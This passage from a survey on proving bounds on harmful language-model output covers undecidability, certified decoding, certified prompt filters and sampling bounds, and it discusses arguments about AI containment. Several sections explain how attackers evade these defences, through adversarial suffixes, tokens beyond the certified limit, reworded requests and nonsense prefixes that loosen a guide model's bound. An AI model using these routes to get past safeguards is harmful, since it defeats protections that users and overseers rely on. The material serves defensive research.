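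Like other hardness results, these theorems concern whole classes of networks and don't establish how hard it is to check a particular trained model. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange note that incomplete methods, which sometimes fail to give an answer, are still possible. Existing verifiers for transformers are of this kind. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* says that there are few of them and that they mostly check robustness, meaning whether small changes to an input can change the output.

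## When no program can decide which texts are harmful

In the cases so far, the developer had a harm test that gives an answer for every finished text. For some kinds of harm, no such test is correct for every text. If a chatbot replies with code, the harm may depend on what the code does when run, and no program can work that out for every piece of code.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards, looking for one that is not the sum of two primes. If it finds one, it performs a forbidden action, such as deleting the user's files. Goldbach's conjecture, which was still open in November 2026, is that no such number exists, so the program is harmless if and only if the conjecture is true. Running the program for a while would not show whether it is harmless, because the conjecture holds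 for every even number up to 4 × 10^18.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that almost every question about what programs do has this difficulty. If a property depends only on a program's behaviour, and some programs have it and others don't, then by Rice's theorem no checker can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

The proof for file deletion uses the halting problem. For any Turing machine M, one can write a program that simulates M with no visible effect and then deletes the user's files. This program deletes the files only if M halts, so a checker that always recognised file-deleting programs would solve the halting problem. To prove the same result for another property, the deletion step is replaced with one that imitates a program that has the property. If a program that runs forever and does nothing has the property, the replacement step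 imitates a program that lacks it instead.

The theorem is about a program's behaviour, so it doesn't apply to its wording. A computer can check whether a text contains the command "rm". The theorem also doesn't apply to behaviour within a time limit. To find out whether a program deletes files in its first million steps, a checker can run those steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the program can do no damage. Nor does the theorem rule out judging individual programs. For example, a program that prints "hello" and stops is clearly harmless.

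A checker can at least confirm that a program is harmful, by running it until the forbidden action happens. It cannot confirm harmlessness this way, since the next step may be the harmful one. Pérez-Acle proved that no other kind of machine-checkable evidence closes this gap for every safe program. Two other rules are worse:

| Rule for the program | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
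|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | yes | no |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets it reads | no | no |
| Eventually answer every request | no | no |

For the second rule, suppose the program has published a word after reading one secret but has published nothing yet after reading the other. The difference may be a leak, or the second run may be slower.

### A recipient who carries out any program

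In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) apply this theory to filters that screen a language model's output. They call a filter exact if it blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one. For a model that can produce every finite text, they prove that an exact filter exists if and only if some program can decide which texts are forbidden. A softmax model with no length limit can produce every finite text if it samples from its full distribution.

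If no program can decide which texts are forbidden, any filter that blocks all of them also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. If it blocked only finitely many permitted texts, the developer could add them to the filter as exceptions, and the filter would be exact.

A text can also do harm through the person or machine that receives it. Amer and colleagues model a recipient as anything that responds to a message with a sequence of actions, some of them harmful. They call the recipient instructable if there is a mechanical way to turn any computer program into a message that makes the recipient perform exactly that program's actions. For such a recipient, the set of harmful messages is undecidable:

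1. Take any Turing machine M.
2. Write a program that simulates M without acting, and then performs a harmful action if M halts.
3. Turn this program into a message.
4. The recipient of the message performs the harmful action exactly if M halts.

A program that recognised harmful messages would therefore solve the halting problem.

No program can even list the harmless messages. Suppose one could, so that it eventually listed every harmless message and never listed a harmful one. A developer could then run it alongside M. Either M would halt or the message from step 3 would appear on the list, so the developer would always find out whether M halts, which is impossible.

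The proof needs a recipient that carries out every program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. A computer that runs any code it receives and never interrupts it comes close, but its memory is finite. People don't come close, and Amer and colleagues say their result is not a theorem about persuasion. They add that an AI agent isn't instructable in this sense just because it reads documents and can be influenced by them.

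Another possible rule forbids false statements. For statements of arithmetic that use both addition and multiplication, no program can list all the true ones or all the false ones. With addition alone, a program can decide which are true.

When harm is undecidable, checking even a trivial language model is impossible in general. Suppose a model has only one prompt and answers it with the same text 99% of the time. Answering the total-harm question with τ = 1/2 then means deciding whether that text is harmful. The difficulty comes entirely from judging the text, whereas Chen and colleagues' undecidability proof required a recurrent network that could simulate a Turing machine.

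Limiting the length of the text helps only in principle. There are finitely many texts of up to n tokens, so a correct table of the harmful ones exists, and a filter could look up each text in it. But Amer and colleagues proved that no algorithm can produce this table for every n, because a short text can describe an extremely long computation. In 2010 Pavel Kropitz found a six-state Turing machine that halts after more than 10^36,534 steps, although its twelve rules fit on one line. A program that simulated this machine and then deleted the user's files would be harmful under a definition with no time limit. No computer would ever reach the deletion, so a definition with a time limit is more useful.

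### Arguments about alignment as a whole

Several papers use similar proofs to argue that nobody can verify the safety of advanced AI in general. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues use the construction from the proof of Rice's theorem, with an action that harms humans as the second step. They assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program and takes the state of the world as its input. They conclude that no control program can always stop the machine when it would do harm and let it run otherwise.

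*On Controllability of AI* (2020) notes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs. It can still apply to a single fixed machine if that machine runs any program a user submits, because the arbitrary program then arrives as input. But the machine must also run the program for as long as it takes and then do harm, which rules out a system that stops every task after an hour. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses the theorems of Gödel and Turing to conclude that any "sufficiently expressive" AI system behaves unpredictably. If that means a system that can run every program, no machine with finite memory qualifies.

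In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) responds to the objection that real machines are finite. He concedes that a program can check one fixed finite system by exhaustive search, but argues that a guarantee must cover all possible finite hardware. Boris Trakhtenbrot published a theorem in 1950 showing that no program can decide for every logical statement whether it holds in all finite structures. The proof describes a complete run of a Turing machine as a finite structure, which exists only if the machine halts. This step needs structures of unlimited size, whereas a developer who knows what hardware a model will run on has only a finite list of cases to check.

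Gumbau Mezquita also considers AI systems that modify themselves. No program can decide, for every starting system, whether a safety property will survive the next modification. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting safety certificate. This doesn't follow, because the theorem only rules out a checker that works for every starting system. For example, a system could answer only from a table of approved replies and add one approved reply with each modification. Its behaviour would keep changing, but a short proof would show that all its future versions give only approved replies.

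A third argument in the paper concerns verifiers that check a system's behaviour on finitely many inputs. Any such verifier that passes systems that behave correctly on those inputs will also pass some system that misbehaves on all the others. This is a good reason not to treat testing as proof, but a verifier can also read the system's code. For example, the code of a program that always prints "hello" is enough to establish its behaviour on infinitely many inputs.

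Pérez-Acle states the conditions for a narrower theorem about rulebooks, which are finite sets of rules in which a machine can check the evidence for every approval. Any rulebook that approves only safe programs fails to approve some safe program about as long as the rulebook's own checking code. This program searches for evidence that the rulebook approves it, and performs a forbidden action if it finds any. Approval would make the program unsafe, so a rulebook that approves only safe programs never approves it. The search therefore never ends, and the program is safe. The proof depends on a program written against this particular rulebook and on unlimited running time.

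If a program can run for at most T steps, a checker can always determine whether it does harm, but for some programs the checker needs roughly T steps itself. Such a program runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker is wrong if it answers before the program's time runs out. This is manageable for code with a one-minute limit and a single known input, because the developer can run it in a sandbox for a minute. Deciding whether code is safe on every input is NP-hard even with a time limit, just as the any-prompt question is, because the code can check whether its input solves a formula.

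*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) also cites computational limits as an obstacle to verifying alignment, but grants that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions.

### Building only from parts that halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no program can check whether an arbitrary AI system has a desired property, but argue that developers don't have to build arbitrary systems. A developer could start from a finite set of components, each proven to halt and have that property, and combine them only in ways that preserve both.

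Halting is easy to guarantee for a single run of an ordinary neural network, because each layer does a fixed amount of computation. It is harder to guarantee for systems that loop, such as a language model that writes until it draws an end-of-text token, or an agent that calls the model repeatedly. Melo and colleagues suggest adding a counter that stops the whole system after a fixed number of steps.

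If a system always halts and its inputs have a limited length, a program can check every input. Melo and colleagues call this case decidable but intractable. They suggest designing systems so that a check takes something like 2^80 steps, instead of the 2^1,000,000 needed to check every state of a one-megabit memory. But 2^80 steps are only enough to try every five-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000.

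Melo and colleagues propose an easier alternative, which is to run the harm test on every output and replace any output that fails with a fixed reply that passes. The system then passes the test on every prompt, and the developer doesn't have to search for bad prompts. This method needs a harm test that always returns an answer, so it cannot exactly enforce an undecidable definition of harm. They say that the main practical difficulty is defining the test, and that a guarantee of halting doesn't make a system aligned.

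Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking an arbitrary specification can be PSPACE-hard even for one finite system. This objection concerns the amount of computation required, and Melo and colleagues already concede that exhaustive checking is intractable.

### A test that errs on the side of caution

When harm is undecidable, a developer can replace it with a decidable test that flags every harmful text and some harmless ones. For programs in a simple language with a single instruction for deleting files, the test could flag every program that contains the instruction, even if the program never reaches it. Since every harmful text is flagged,

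probability of harmful text ≤ probability of flagged text

Any sound upper bound on the probability of flagged text is therefore also an upper bound on the probability of harm. The same isn't true of lower bounds, so a cautious test can support a proof of safety but not a proof of risk. For example, a verifier might prove that a model writes flagged programs 20% of the time, even though none of those programs would ever delete anything. The tests in BEAVER's experiments aren't cautious, because they can also miss harmful text.

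Engineers already use cautious tests for ordinary software. Pérez-Acle gives the example of eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system. Its verifier accepts only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones.

A test can wrongly reject many safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured how many on every possible program in a family of tiny machines. A test that rejected any program containing the forbidden action accepted 71.9% of the safe programs with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. For the rule about secrets, a test that rejected every program that published anything accepted 35.3% of the safe programs with three states and 10.9% of those with five. These tests were crude, and a better one would reject fewer safe programs, since machines this small can be checked exactly.

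Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. Running each program for 128 steps caught every unsafe one among those whose true status was known. An 8-step run missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions. Programs that cause harm only after many steps therefore seem to be rare unless someone writes them on purpose, but an attacker can ask a chatbot to write one.

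A cautious filter for an undecidable kind of harm must reject infinitely many harmless texts, but a model may rarely produce them. Amer and colleagues point out that, for any given model, some finite list of texts accounts for nearly all the probability. A filter that passed only the harmless texts on this list would block every harmful text and almost never block a harmless one. But building it would require working out which texts on the list are harmless, and no algorithm can do that for every list. For replies of 1,000 tokens, the list would also be far too long to store.

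Amer and colleagues add that wrongly rejecting text can also affect safety. For example, a security tool might withhold an unfamiliar approach that someone needs in order to recognise a vulnerability.

Even when a program can decide which texts are harmful, it may take too much computation to run. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably tell harmful prompts from innocent ones.

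If the harm is an action by a program, the developer can intercept the action instead of judging the text. Amer and colleagues describe a monitor that watches a running program and stops it just before it performs a forbidden action. The monitor catches every violation and never stops a program that keeps to the rules, which no filter that only reads the program's text can do. It has to observe every action and be able to block it. It cannot help when delivering the text is itself the harm, because it would then have to decide whether the text is harmful before letting it through.

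## Systems built so that a bound holds for every prompt

A monitor that blocks forbidden actions works whatever the prompt, and developers can apply the same idea to text. Deciding whether some prompt makes an arbitrary model assign high probability to harmful text is at least NP-hard. But a developer who can change how the system produces its replies may be able to choose a procedure that limits harm for every prompt.

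### A second model that never receives the prompt

Emde and colleagues designed such a procedure, called VALID, for chatbots that should stay on one subject. It uses two language models. The large model L takes the prompt x and generates a reply y. The guide model G is much smaller, and developers train it only on text about the subject. G never receives the prompt. VALID uses it only to compute G(y), the probability of the reply as a text on its own.

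The developer chooses a strictness setting k and a maximum number of attempts T. VALID then works as follows:

1. Draw a reply y from the large model and count its tokens, N.
2. Return y if L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y).
3. Otherwise discard y and try again, up to T attempts in all.
4. If every attempt fails, refuse to answer.

With k = 5, the large model's probability can exceed the guide's by a factor of up to 32 per token on average, and a smaller k lowers this limit.

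Let M(y | x) be the probability that the whole system returns y. Emde and colleagues prove that, for every prompt x and every text y,

M(y | x) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y)

The bound follows from two cases for each text y. If L(y | x) is above 2^(kN) × G(y), step 2 always discards y, so the system never returns it. Otherwise, each attempt produces y with probability at most 2^(kN) × G(y), and there are at most T attempts, so the system returns y with probability at most T × 2^(kN) × G(y). This bound doesn't depend on the prompt, so it also covers jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet.

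Suppose a medical chatbot uses k = 5 and T = 1, and consider two replies of 20 tokens each:

| | Advice on tax fraud | Answer to a medical question |
|---|---|---|
| Guide's probability per token | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| G(y) | 10^-60 | 10^-26 |
| Upper bound, 2^100 × G(y) | 1.3 × 10^-30 | 12,000 |

A jailbreak might make the large model give each token of the tax advice a probability of 0.9. The whole text then has probability 0.12, which is about 10^29 times the bound, so VALID discards it. If the large model gives each token of the medical answer a probability of 0.5, the ratio is 10 per token and the answer passes. The developer wants good answers to be unrestricted, and the bound of 12,000 doesn't restrict this one because a probability can't exceed 1.

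A jailbreak that makes a forbidden text more probable only makes VALID more likely to reject it. An attacker who wants that exact text needs a prompt that keeps the text's probability just under the bound. Emde and colleagues use the sentence "The cow drinks milk" as an example. A request to repeat the sentence makes it very probable, so VALID may reject it. VALID could accept the same sentence as an answer to "Which animal drinks milk?" because the model would rarely answer in exactly those words.

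The bound shrinks as a text gets longer only if the geometric mean of the guide's per-token probabilities is below 2^-k, which is 1/32 in this example. If the mean is higher, the bound grows with length and soon exceeds 1.

### How tight the bounds were, and what they cost

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on three subjects:

| Subject | Large model | Guide model's parameters | Off-topic texts |
|---|---|---|---|
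| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma 2 2B | 34 million | film reviews, an old Bible and other texts |
| Computer science news | Gemma 2 2B | 109 million | other newsgroup topics and the texts above |
| Medical questions | Llama 3 8B | 184 million | answers to non-medical questions |

When k was set so that VALID wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic texts, 95% of the off-topic texts for each subject had a bound below 10^-10. On the medical task, the median bound was about 24 orders of magnitude below the probability that the large model gave the same text after an ordinary prompt.

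A developer would more likely start from the threshold ε of the domain certificate and set k so that no forbidden text on a list has a bound above ε. At ε = 10^-5, VALID rejected 15% of good medical replies when it had only one attempt. On PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions, the score fell from 73.4% without VALID to 66.7% at ε = 10^-5 and 47.7% at ε = 10^-10. The busy chatbot from the beginning needs an ε of about 10^-9, so its score would fall by most of the 25.7 points lost at ε = 10^-10.

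The system did much worse on medical questions from MMLU, a general knowledge exam. It scored 37.1% at ε = 1, which guarantees nothing, and 14.1% at ε = 10^-10. The guide was trained on PubMedQA and gave low probabilities to many correct answers written in a different style. Emde and colleagues expect that training it on MMLU-style questions would help.

Allowing VALID five attempts instead of one roughly halved the number of replies it wrongly rejected when k was above 2, while making each bound only five times as large. The guide takes little compute to train (about two hours on eight GPUs for the medical one), but it could not replace the large model. On a toy task with strings of characters, a small model trained only on the target task produced valid answers 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for the larger one.

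### From each listed text to all harmful text

The theorem gives a bound for every text, but the ε in the experiments is only the largest bound on a finite list of off-topic examples. A forbidden text that isn't on the list may have a higher bound, especially if the guide assigns it high probability. In the newsgroup data, the most probable strings included meaningless repetitions of "Nanaimo British Columbia", so Emde and colleagues reported the 99.99th percentile for that dataset instead of the maximum. In the medical test, they concentrated on replies of at least 10 tokens because shorter ones can be ambiguous. For example, "10 million people every year" could be about geography or a disease.

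A bigger problem is that the certificate limits each text separately. Suppose all replies have N tokens, and let G(F) be the total probability that the guide writes a forbidden text. Adding up the bounds gives

total probability of forbidden text ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(F)

This removes the search over prompts and leaves the total-harm question for one small model with no prompt. Computing such a total exactly is #P-hard in general, but the factor that multiplies it in the bound is a more serious obstacle. With k = 5, that factor is about 10^30 for 20 tokens and 10^150 for 100 tokens. If the guide wrote forbidden text one time in a billion, the bound for 20-token replies would be about 10^21, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

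Results from Emde and colleagues suggest that this gap matters in practice. They also tested replies that Llama itself wrote, again with k set to reject 10% of on-topic replies. For a tenth of the replies to off-topic questions, the bound was at least 10^8 times Llama's own probability for the reply. With one attempt, VALID returns a reply exactly when Llama's probability for it is no higher than the bound. It would therefore have returned at least a tenth of the replies to off-topic questions, however small the probability of each wording.

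A developer could replace 2^(kN) with a constant such as 1,024, which would limit the total to 1,024 × T × G(F). A guide that wrote forbidden text with probability 10^-12 would then be enough to meet a threshold of about 10^-9. But the ratio between the two models' probabilities also grows with length for good replies. If the large model gives each token a probability of 0.1 and the guide gives it 0.05, the ratio for a 100-token reply is 2^100, which exceeds the constant, so the reply is rejected. Emde and colleagues let the allowance grow with length for this reason.

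*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a rule whose bounds can be added together. The developer has several models and assumes that at least s of them are safe. In each round, the program draws a text from a randomly chosen model. It accepts the text with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all the models' probabilities for it. If the program accepts nothing in R rounds, it gives no answer.

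Each round therefore returns a given text with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it. This is at most the average over the s safe models. Summing over all harmful texts and all R rounds shows that the system's probability of harm is at most R times the safe models' average. Suppose three of five models each have a 10^-6 chance of giving a harmful reply to some prompt. With ten rounds, the system's chance is at most 10^-5, even if the other two models always write harmful text.

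The system often gives no answer if the models rarely agree on a wording, which is likely for long replies. The bound holds for every prompt only if at least s models are safe on each prompt, although they can be different models each time. The developer has to assume this or prove it, and a proof would again have to cover every prompt. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) builds on this method. It assumes that safe models outnumber unsafe ones, and its system excludes models that it identifies as unsafe for a task.

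Another weakness of VALID is that the guide evaluates a reply without its context. "Once a year" is a sensible answer from a tax chatbot to a question about tax reports, but it could also pass as an answer to "How often should I shower?" Emde and colleagues suggest training the large model to repeat the subject of the question in its answer.

A small guide also captures little of a text's meaning, and may not distinguish a sentence from a similar one with the opposite meaning. Dangerous medical advice uses much the same vocabulary as good medical advice, so VALID may let it through. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably cannot align a model and can only keep it from discussing other subjects. An attacker could also ask the large model to begin its reply with a nonsense string that raises the probability the guide assigns to the rest. The theorem still holds for the resulting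 text, but its bound may be looser.

### Constraints that a finite automaton can check

If the developer can write a rule as a deterministic finite automaton, the system can enforce it exactly. Such a rule can require or forbid a phrase, for example, or limit a reply's length. The automaton reads the reply one token at a time, and its current state and the next token determine its next state. A reply satisfies the rule if the automaton ends in an accepting state.

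For a hidden Markov model, a program can calculate the exact probability that a text will satisfy such a rule. Once the model's hidden state is known, earlier tokens have no further effect on the probabilities of later ones. The automaton's state contains all the information about the earlier tokens that is needed to check the rule. The program therefore needs only one probability for each combination of hidden state, automaton state and number of remaining tokens, however many texts lead to those two states.

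Take a model with hidden states 1 and 2 that writes only the letters a and b, and a rule that forbids "bb". At each step the model moves to its next hidden state and then writes a letter:

- From state 1, it stays in state 1 with probability 0.9 and moves to state 2 with probability 0.1.
- From state 2, it moves to either state with probability 0.5.
- In state 1 it writes b with probability 0.1, and in state 2 it writes b with probability 0.8. Otherwise it writes a.

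The automaton only has to remember whether the last letter was b and whether "bb" has already occurred. If it has not, the probability of avoiding it in the rest of the text is:

| Hidden state | Last letter | 0 letters left | 1 left | 2 left | 3 left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not b | 1 | 1 | 0.949 | 0.903 |
| 1 | b | 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.785 |
| 2 | not b | 1 | 1 | 0.812 | 0.770 |
| 2 | b | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.508 |

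The program fills in the table from left to right. In the second row, with one letter left, the next letter has to be "a", which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. The program computes each later column from only the column before it. With 100 letters left there are about 10^30 possible continuations, but the table still has four rows.

In general, let V(z, s, r) be the probability of satisfying the rule from hidden state z and automaton state s with r tokens left. V(z, s, 0) is 1 if s is an accepting state and 0 if not. For larger r, the program adds up

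p(z′ | z) × p(t | z′) × V(z′, s′, r − 1)

over all next hidden states z′ and next tokens t, where s′ is the automaton's state after reading t. It can first combine all tokens that take the automaton from s to the same s′, which form one edge of the automaton. For a text of n tokens, an automaton with m edges and a model with h hidden states, the work is then proportional to nmh². With 64 tokens, 10 edges and 128 hidden states, that is about 10 million steps.

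This calculation settles the total-harm question for a hidden Markov model when the harm test is a deterministic finite automaton, but it doesn't work directly for a transformer, which has no such small set of states. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) presents Ctrl-G, a system that trains a hidden Markov model on samples from the language model and uses it as a stand-in. At each step, Ctrl-G multiplies the language model's probability for each possible next token by the hidden Markov model's estimate of the chance that the finished reply will satisfy the rule if that token comes next. It then rescales the results to sum to 1 and draws a token.

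### The rule is certain, the probabilities are not

If a token makes the rule impossible to satisfy, its estimate is zero and Ctrl-G never outputs it. Every finished reply therefore satisfies the rule, whatever the prompt. If the rule is that a reply must pass the harm test, the total probability of harm is exactly zero. This requires only that the two models give at least one permitted continuation a probability above zero.

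The automaton alone can provide this guarantee, without the hidden Markov model. A simpler program can use it to block every token that would make the rule impossible to satisfy, and keep the other tokens' probabilities in the same proportions. But the text is often worse. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a sentence ending in "in the park", a tool of this simpler kind wrote disconnected words and added the phrase at the end, while Ctrl-G wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

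Ideally, the system would sample replies from the language model's own distribution, conditioned on the reply satisfying the rule. Ctrl-G only approximates this distribution, and nobody has bounded the error. The hidden Markov model's exact total is therefore not a sound bound on how often the original language model breaks the rule.

The guarantee covers only what the automaton checks. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues split each keyword into its usual tokens and required that token sequence to appear, but to forbid a word, a developer would have to exclude every token sequence that spells it. Even a ban on the text "rm" doesn't stop a script from building the command from two separate letters.

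Work from 2026 improves the approximation and supports more kinds of rules. Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues found in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (2026) that ordinary hidden Markov models make poor use of the text so far. One such model made almost the same prediction after "they fired the coach after just one" as it did when "employee" replaced "coach". Their method uses the language model's internal representation of the text to estimate the current hidden state, and keeps everything else fixed so that the program can reuse its table. This reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 10% to 15%.

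The method satisfied every rule about required words. It also lowered the average toxicity score of generated text from 0.254 to 0.015 and increased generation time by 14%. The toxicity result is an experimental average, though, and doesn't guarantee that any particular prompt is safe.

Some rules need very large deterministic automata. For example, if the 20th token from the end must be a keyword, a deterministic automaton has to track which of the last 20 tokens were keywords, which takes about a million states. A nondeterministic automaton, which can have several possible next states and accepts if any path succeeds, needs only about 20. But several paths may accept the same text, so summing over paths would count that text more than once. Computing the exact total without double counting is #P-hard.

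Sun and Meel (2026), in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, use random sampling to approximate the total in polynomial time, within any chosen relative error and with any chosen confidence below certainty. They tested their system, NFA-LM, on 500 rules with a limit of 256 seconds each. These are the results for Gemma-4-E2B, where XGrammar is a tool that only blocks tokens:

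| Method | Rules satisfied | Average time | Quality of successful outputs, from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 227 | 1.0 s | 2.70 |
| XGrammar | 500 | 2.5 s | 1.84 |
| Ctrl-G | 217 | 155.6 s | 2.71 |
| NFA-LM | 500 | 28.5 s | 2.48 |

Ctrl-G failed mostly on rules that need large automata. In the cases that Sun and Meel could check exactly, NFA-LM's error relative to the hidden Markov model was at most 0.3%, while the permitted error was 10%. They note that they have no bound on the difference between the hidden Markov model and the language model.

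Finite automata are also poorly suited to nested syntax, as in the data format JSON or the database language SQL, because they need a separate state for each possible sequence of open brackets. With two kinds of bracket nested 20 deep, there are about a million sequences. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (Scribner, Vergari and Belle, 2026) uses pushdown automata, which store open brackets on a stack, and shows that a program can still calculate the hidden Markov model's total exactly in polynomial time. A developer could use this to make every output a valid query in a restricted version of SQL with no command for deleting data.

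### A filter that checks shortened prompts

Few kinds of harm can be described by a formal grammar, so many developers rely on a classifier that labels prompts as harmful or safe. If the system refuses every prompt that the classifier labels harmful, a proof that the classifier labels certain prompts harmful also proves that the system refuses them.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gave an early guarantee of this kind. Attackers had found they could get past a model's training by adding a string of nonsense to a harmful request. The paper's method, erase-and-check, runs a safety filter on the prompt and on every version with up to d tokens removed from the end. It rejects the prompt if the filter labels any of these harmful.

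If an attacker added at most d tokens to the end of a request, one of the shortened versions that erase-and-check tests is the original request. So if the filter recognises a request as harmful, erase-and-check also rejects that request with any ending of up to d tokens. For d = 20 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 21 checks cover about 10^90 possible endings.

The guarantee depends on the filter's accuracy. A filter based on Llama 2 detected 92% of 520 harmful requests, and a smaller classifier trained for the purpose detected all 120 in its test set. No added string within the limit can lower these rates, so they are also the certified detection rates. At d = 20, the method correctly passed 97% of safe prompts using Llama 2 and 98% using the smaller classifier.

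Attackers can also add tokens elsewhere, which takes more checks to cover. For a prompt of 100 tokens:

| Added tokens | What the method erases | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 at the end | each possible ending | 21 |
| Up to 20 in one block anywhere | each possible block | about 2,000 |
| Up to 6 scattered anywhere | each possible set of tokens | about 1.3 billion |

In Kumar and colleagues' tests, covering six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt even with the small classifier. Running more checks also makes a false alarm on a safe prompt more likely.

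These guarantees cover only requests that the filter recognises, with up to a fixed number of added tokens. An attacker can add 21 tokens to a request when the system checks for up to 20, or reword the request so that the filter doesn't recognise it.

### Verifying a filter's last layer

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried to prove that a classifier flags every input in a harmful region, without limiting how an attacker might word those inputs. Verifying a complete transformer is difficult because errors in the bounds accumulate across layers until the bounds are almost uninformative, so they verified only the final layer.

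The transformer turns the text into a list of numbers. The final layer multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. A higher sum always gives a higher score. The classifier flags the text if the score is above a threshold.

Kezins and colleagues recorded these lists for 10,000 toxic texts, rotated the axes to get a closer fit, and drew a box around the lists, with a lower and an upper limit for each number. The lowest score in the box can easily be found by taking the lower limit wherever the weight is positive and the upper limit wherever it is negative. Suppose the weights are 2 and −1, the constant is 0, and the box runs from 1 to 3 in the first number and from 0 to 4 in the second. The lowest sum is 2 × 1 − 1 × 4 = −2, which gives a score of 0.12. With a threshold of 0.5, the box contains a point that the classifier would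 miss. A lowest score above the threshold would have proved the whole box safe.

Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. All three failed this test, whether they used one large box or several smaller ones. But a box also contains points that may not correspond to any text, and nobody can convert a point in the box back into a prompt. When Kezins and colleagues looked for an explanation, they found that some of the texts they had used to build the boxes already had scores between 0.002 and 0.070. Any box that contains such a text has to fail, so they could have found much of this result just by running the classifiers on the 10,000 texts.

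They also fitted smooth probability distributions to the harmful points and calculated how much of each distribution the classifier would flag. The share flagged was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT at the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error. A lower threshold raised BERT's share to 100%, but BERT then flagged 59 of 100 harmless test texts. These percentages describe the fitted distributions, but an attacker doesn't choose prompts by drawing from them.

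Even if a box had passed, the proof would guarantee little about actual text. It would cover a new harmful prompt only if the transformer's earlier layers mapped the prompt into the box, and nobody has verified those layers. The single box for Llama contained only 23% of the harmful texts that Kezins and colleagues had held back for testing, although the classifier correctly flagged all of them. All 10,000 texts were examples of toxic language, so the proof also would not cover a request for help with a weapon.

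*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) gives only a statistical bound on the share of attacks that a filter misses. The bound holds for attacks drawn from the same source as the test examples.

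## Estimating rare harmful outputs by sampling

A developer who accepts a small chance of being wrong can replace a proof with a sample of replies. Sampling can be done without the model's weights or token probabilities, and each sample requires only generating one reply and running the harm test once, however many replies are possible. It also avoids computing the #P-hard sum of the probabilities of all harmful texts, because the share of harmful replies in a large sample is close to that sum. The resulting bound on the sum holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%, which means that if many developers followed the same procedure, at least 95% of their bounds would be correct.

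### Three divided by the sample size

Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to some prompt with total probability p, and a developer draws n independent replies. Each reply is harmless with probability 1 − p, so all of them are harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. If the sample contains no harm, the developer can reject every p for which this would have happened less than 5% of the time. The largest p that remains solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

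p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

If 300 sampled replies are all harmless, then p, the probability of a harmful reply, is at most about 1%. Showing that p is at most one in a billion would take about three billion harmless replies. Emde and colleagues' chatbot, which answers 10 requests a second, would need nine and a half years to write that many.

A model that meets the threshold can still fail this test. If p is one in two billion, which is half the threshold, three billion replies will include at least one harmful one 78% of the time. A single harmful reply raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the developer has to keep sampling. For a 95% chance of passing at the first attempt, p must be about 1/60 of the threshold.

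### Intervals and certificates

When a sample contains some harmful replies, the usual tool is the Clopper–Pearson interval (1934). If k of n replies are harmful, the lower end of a 95% interval is the probability p of a harmful reply at which k or more would occur 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the value of p at which k or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. With no harmful replies, the upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n, which is higher than 3/n because the interval divides the 5% chance of error between its two ends.

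The upper ends that Nazeri and colleagues report, 0.052 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.264 for Phi-4, therefore correspond to about 69 and 12 harmless replies. Their budget of 1,000 tokens was too small to generate more replies.

The same calculation works if the prompt is random too. *Lumos* (2025) describes the general method, which is to draw N independent prompts from a chosen distribution, count the acceptable responses, and compute a confidence interval. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to bound how often a model gives unbiased answers when a random prefix, such as a mixture of known jailbreaks, precedes the question. It uses Clopper–Pearson intervals because they contain the true value with at least the stated probability.

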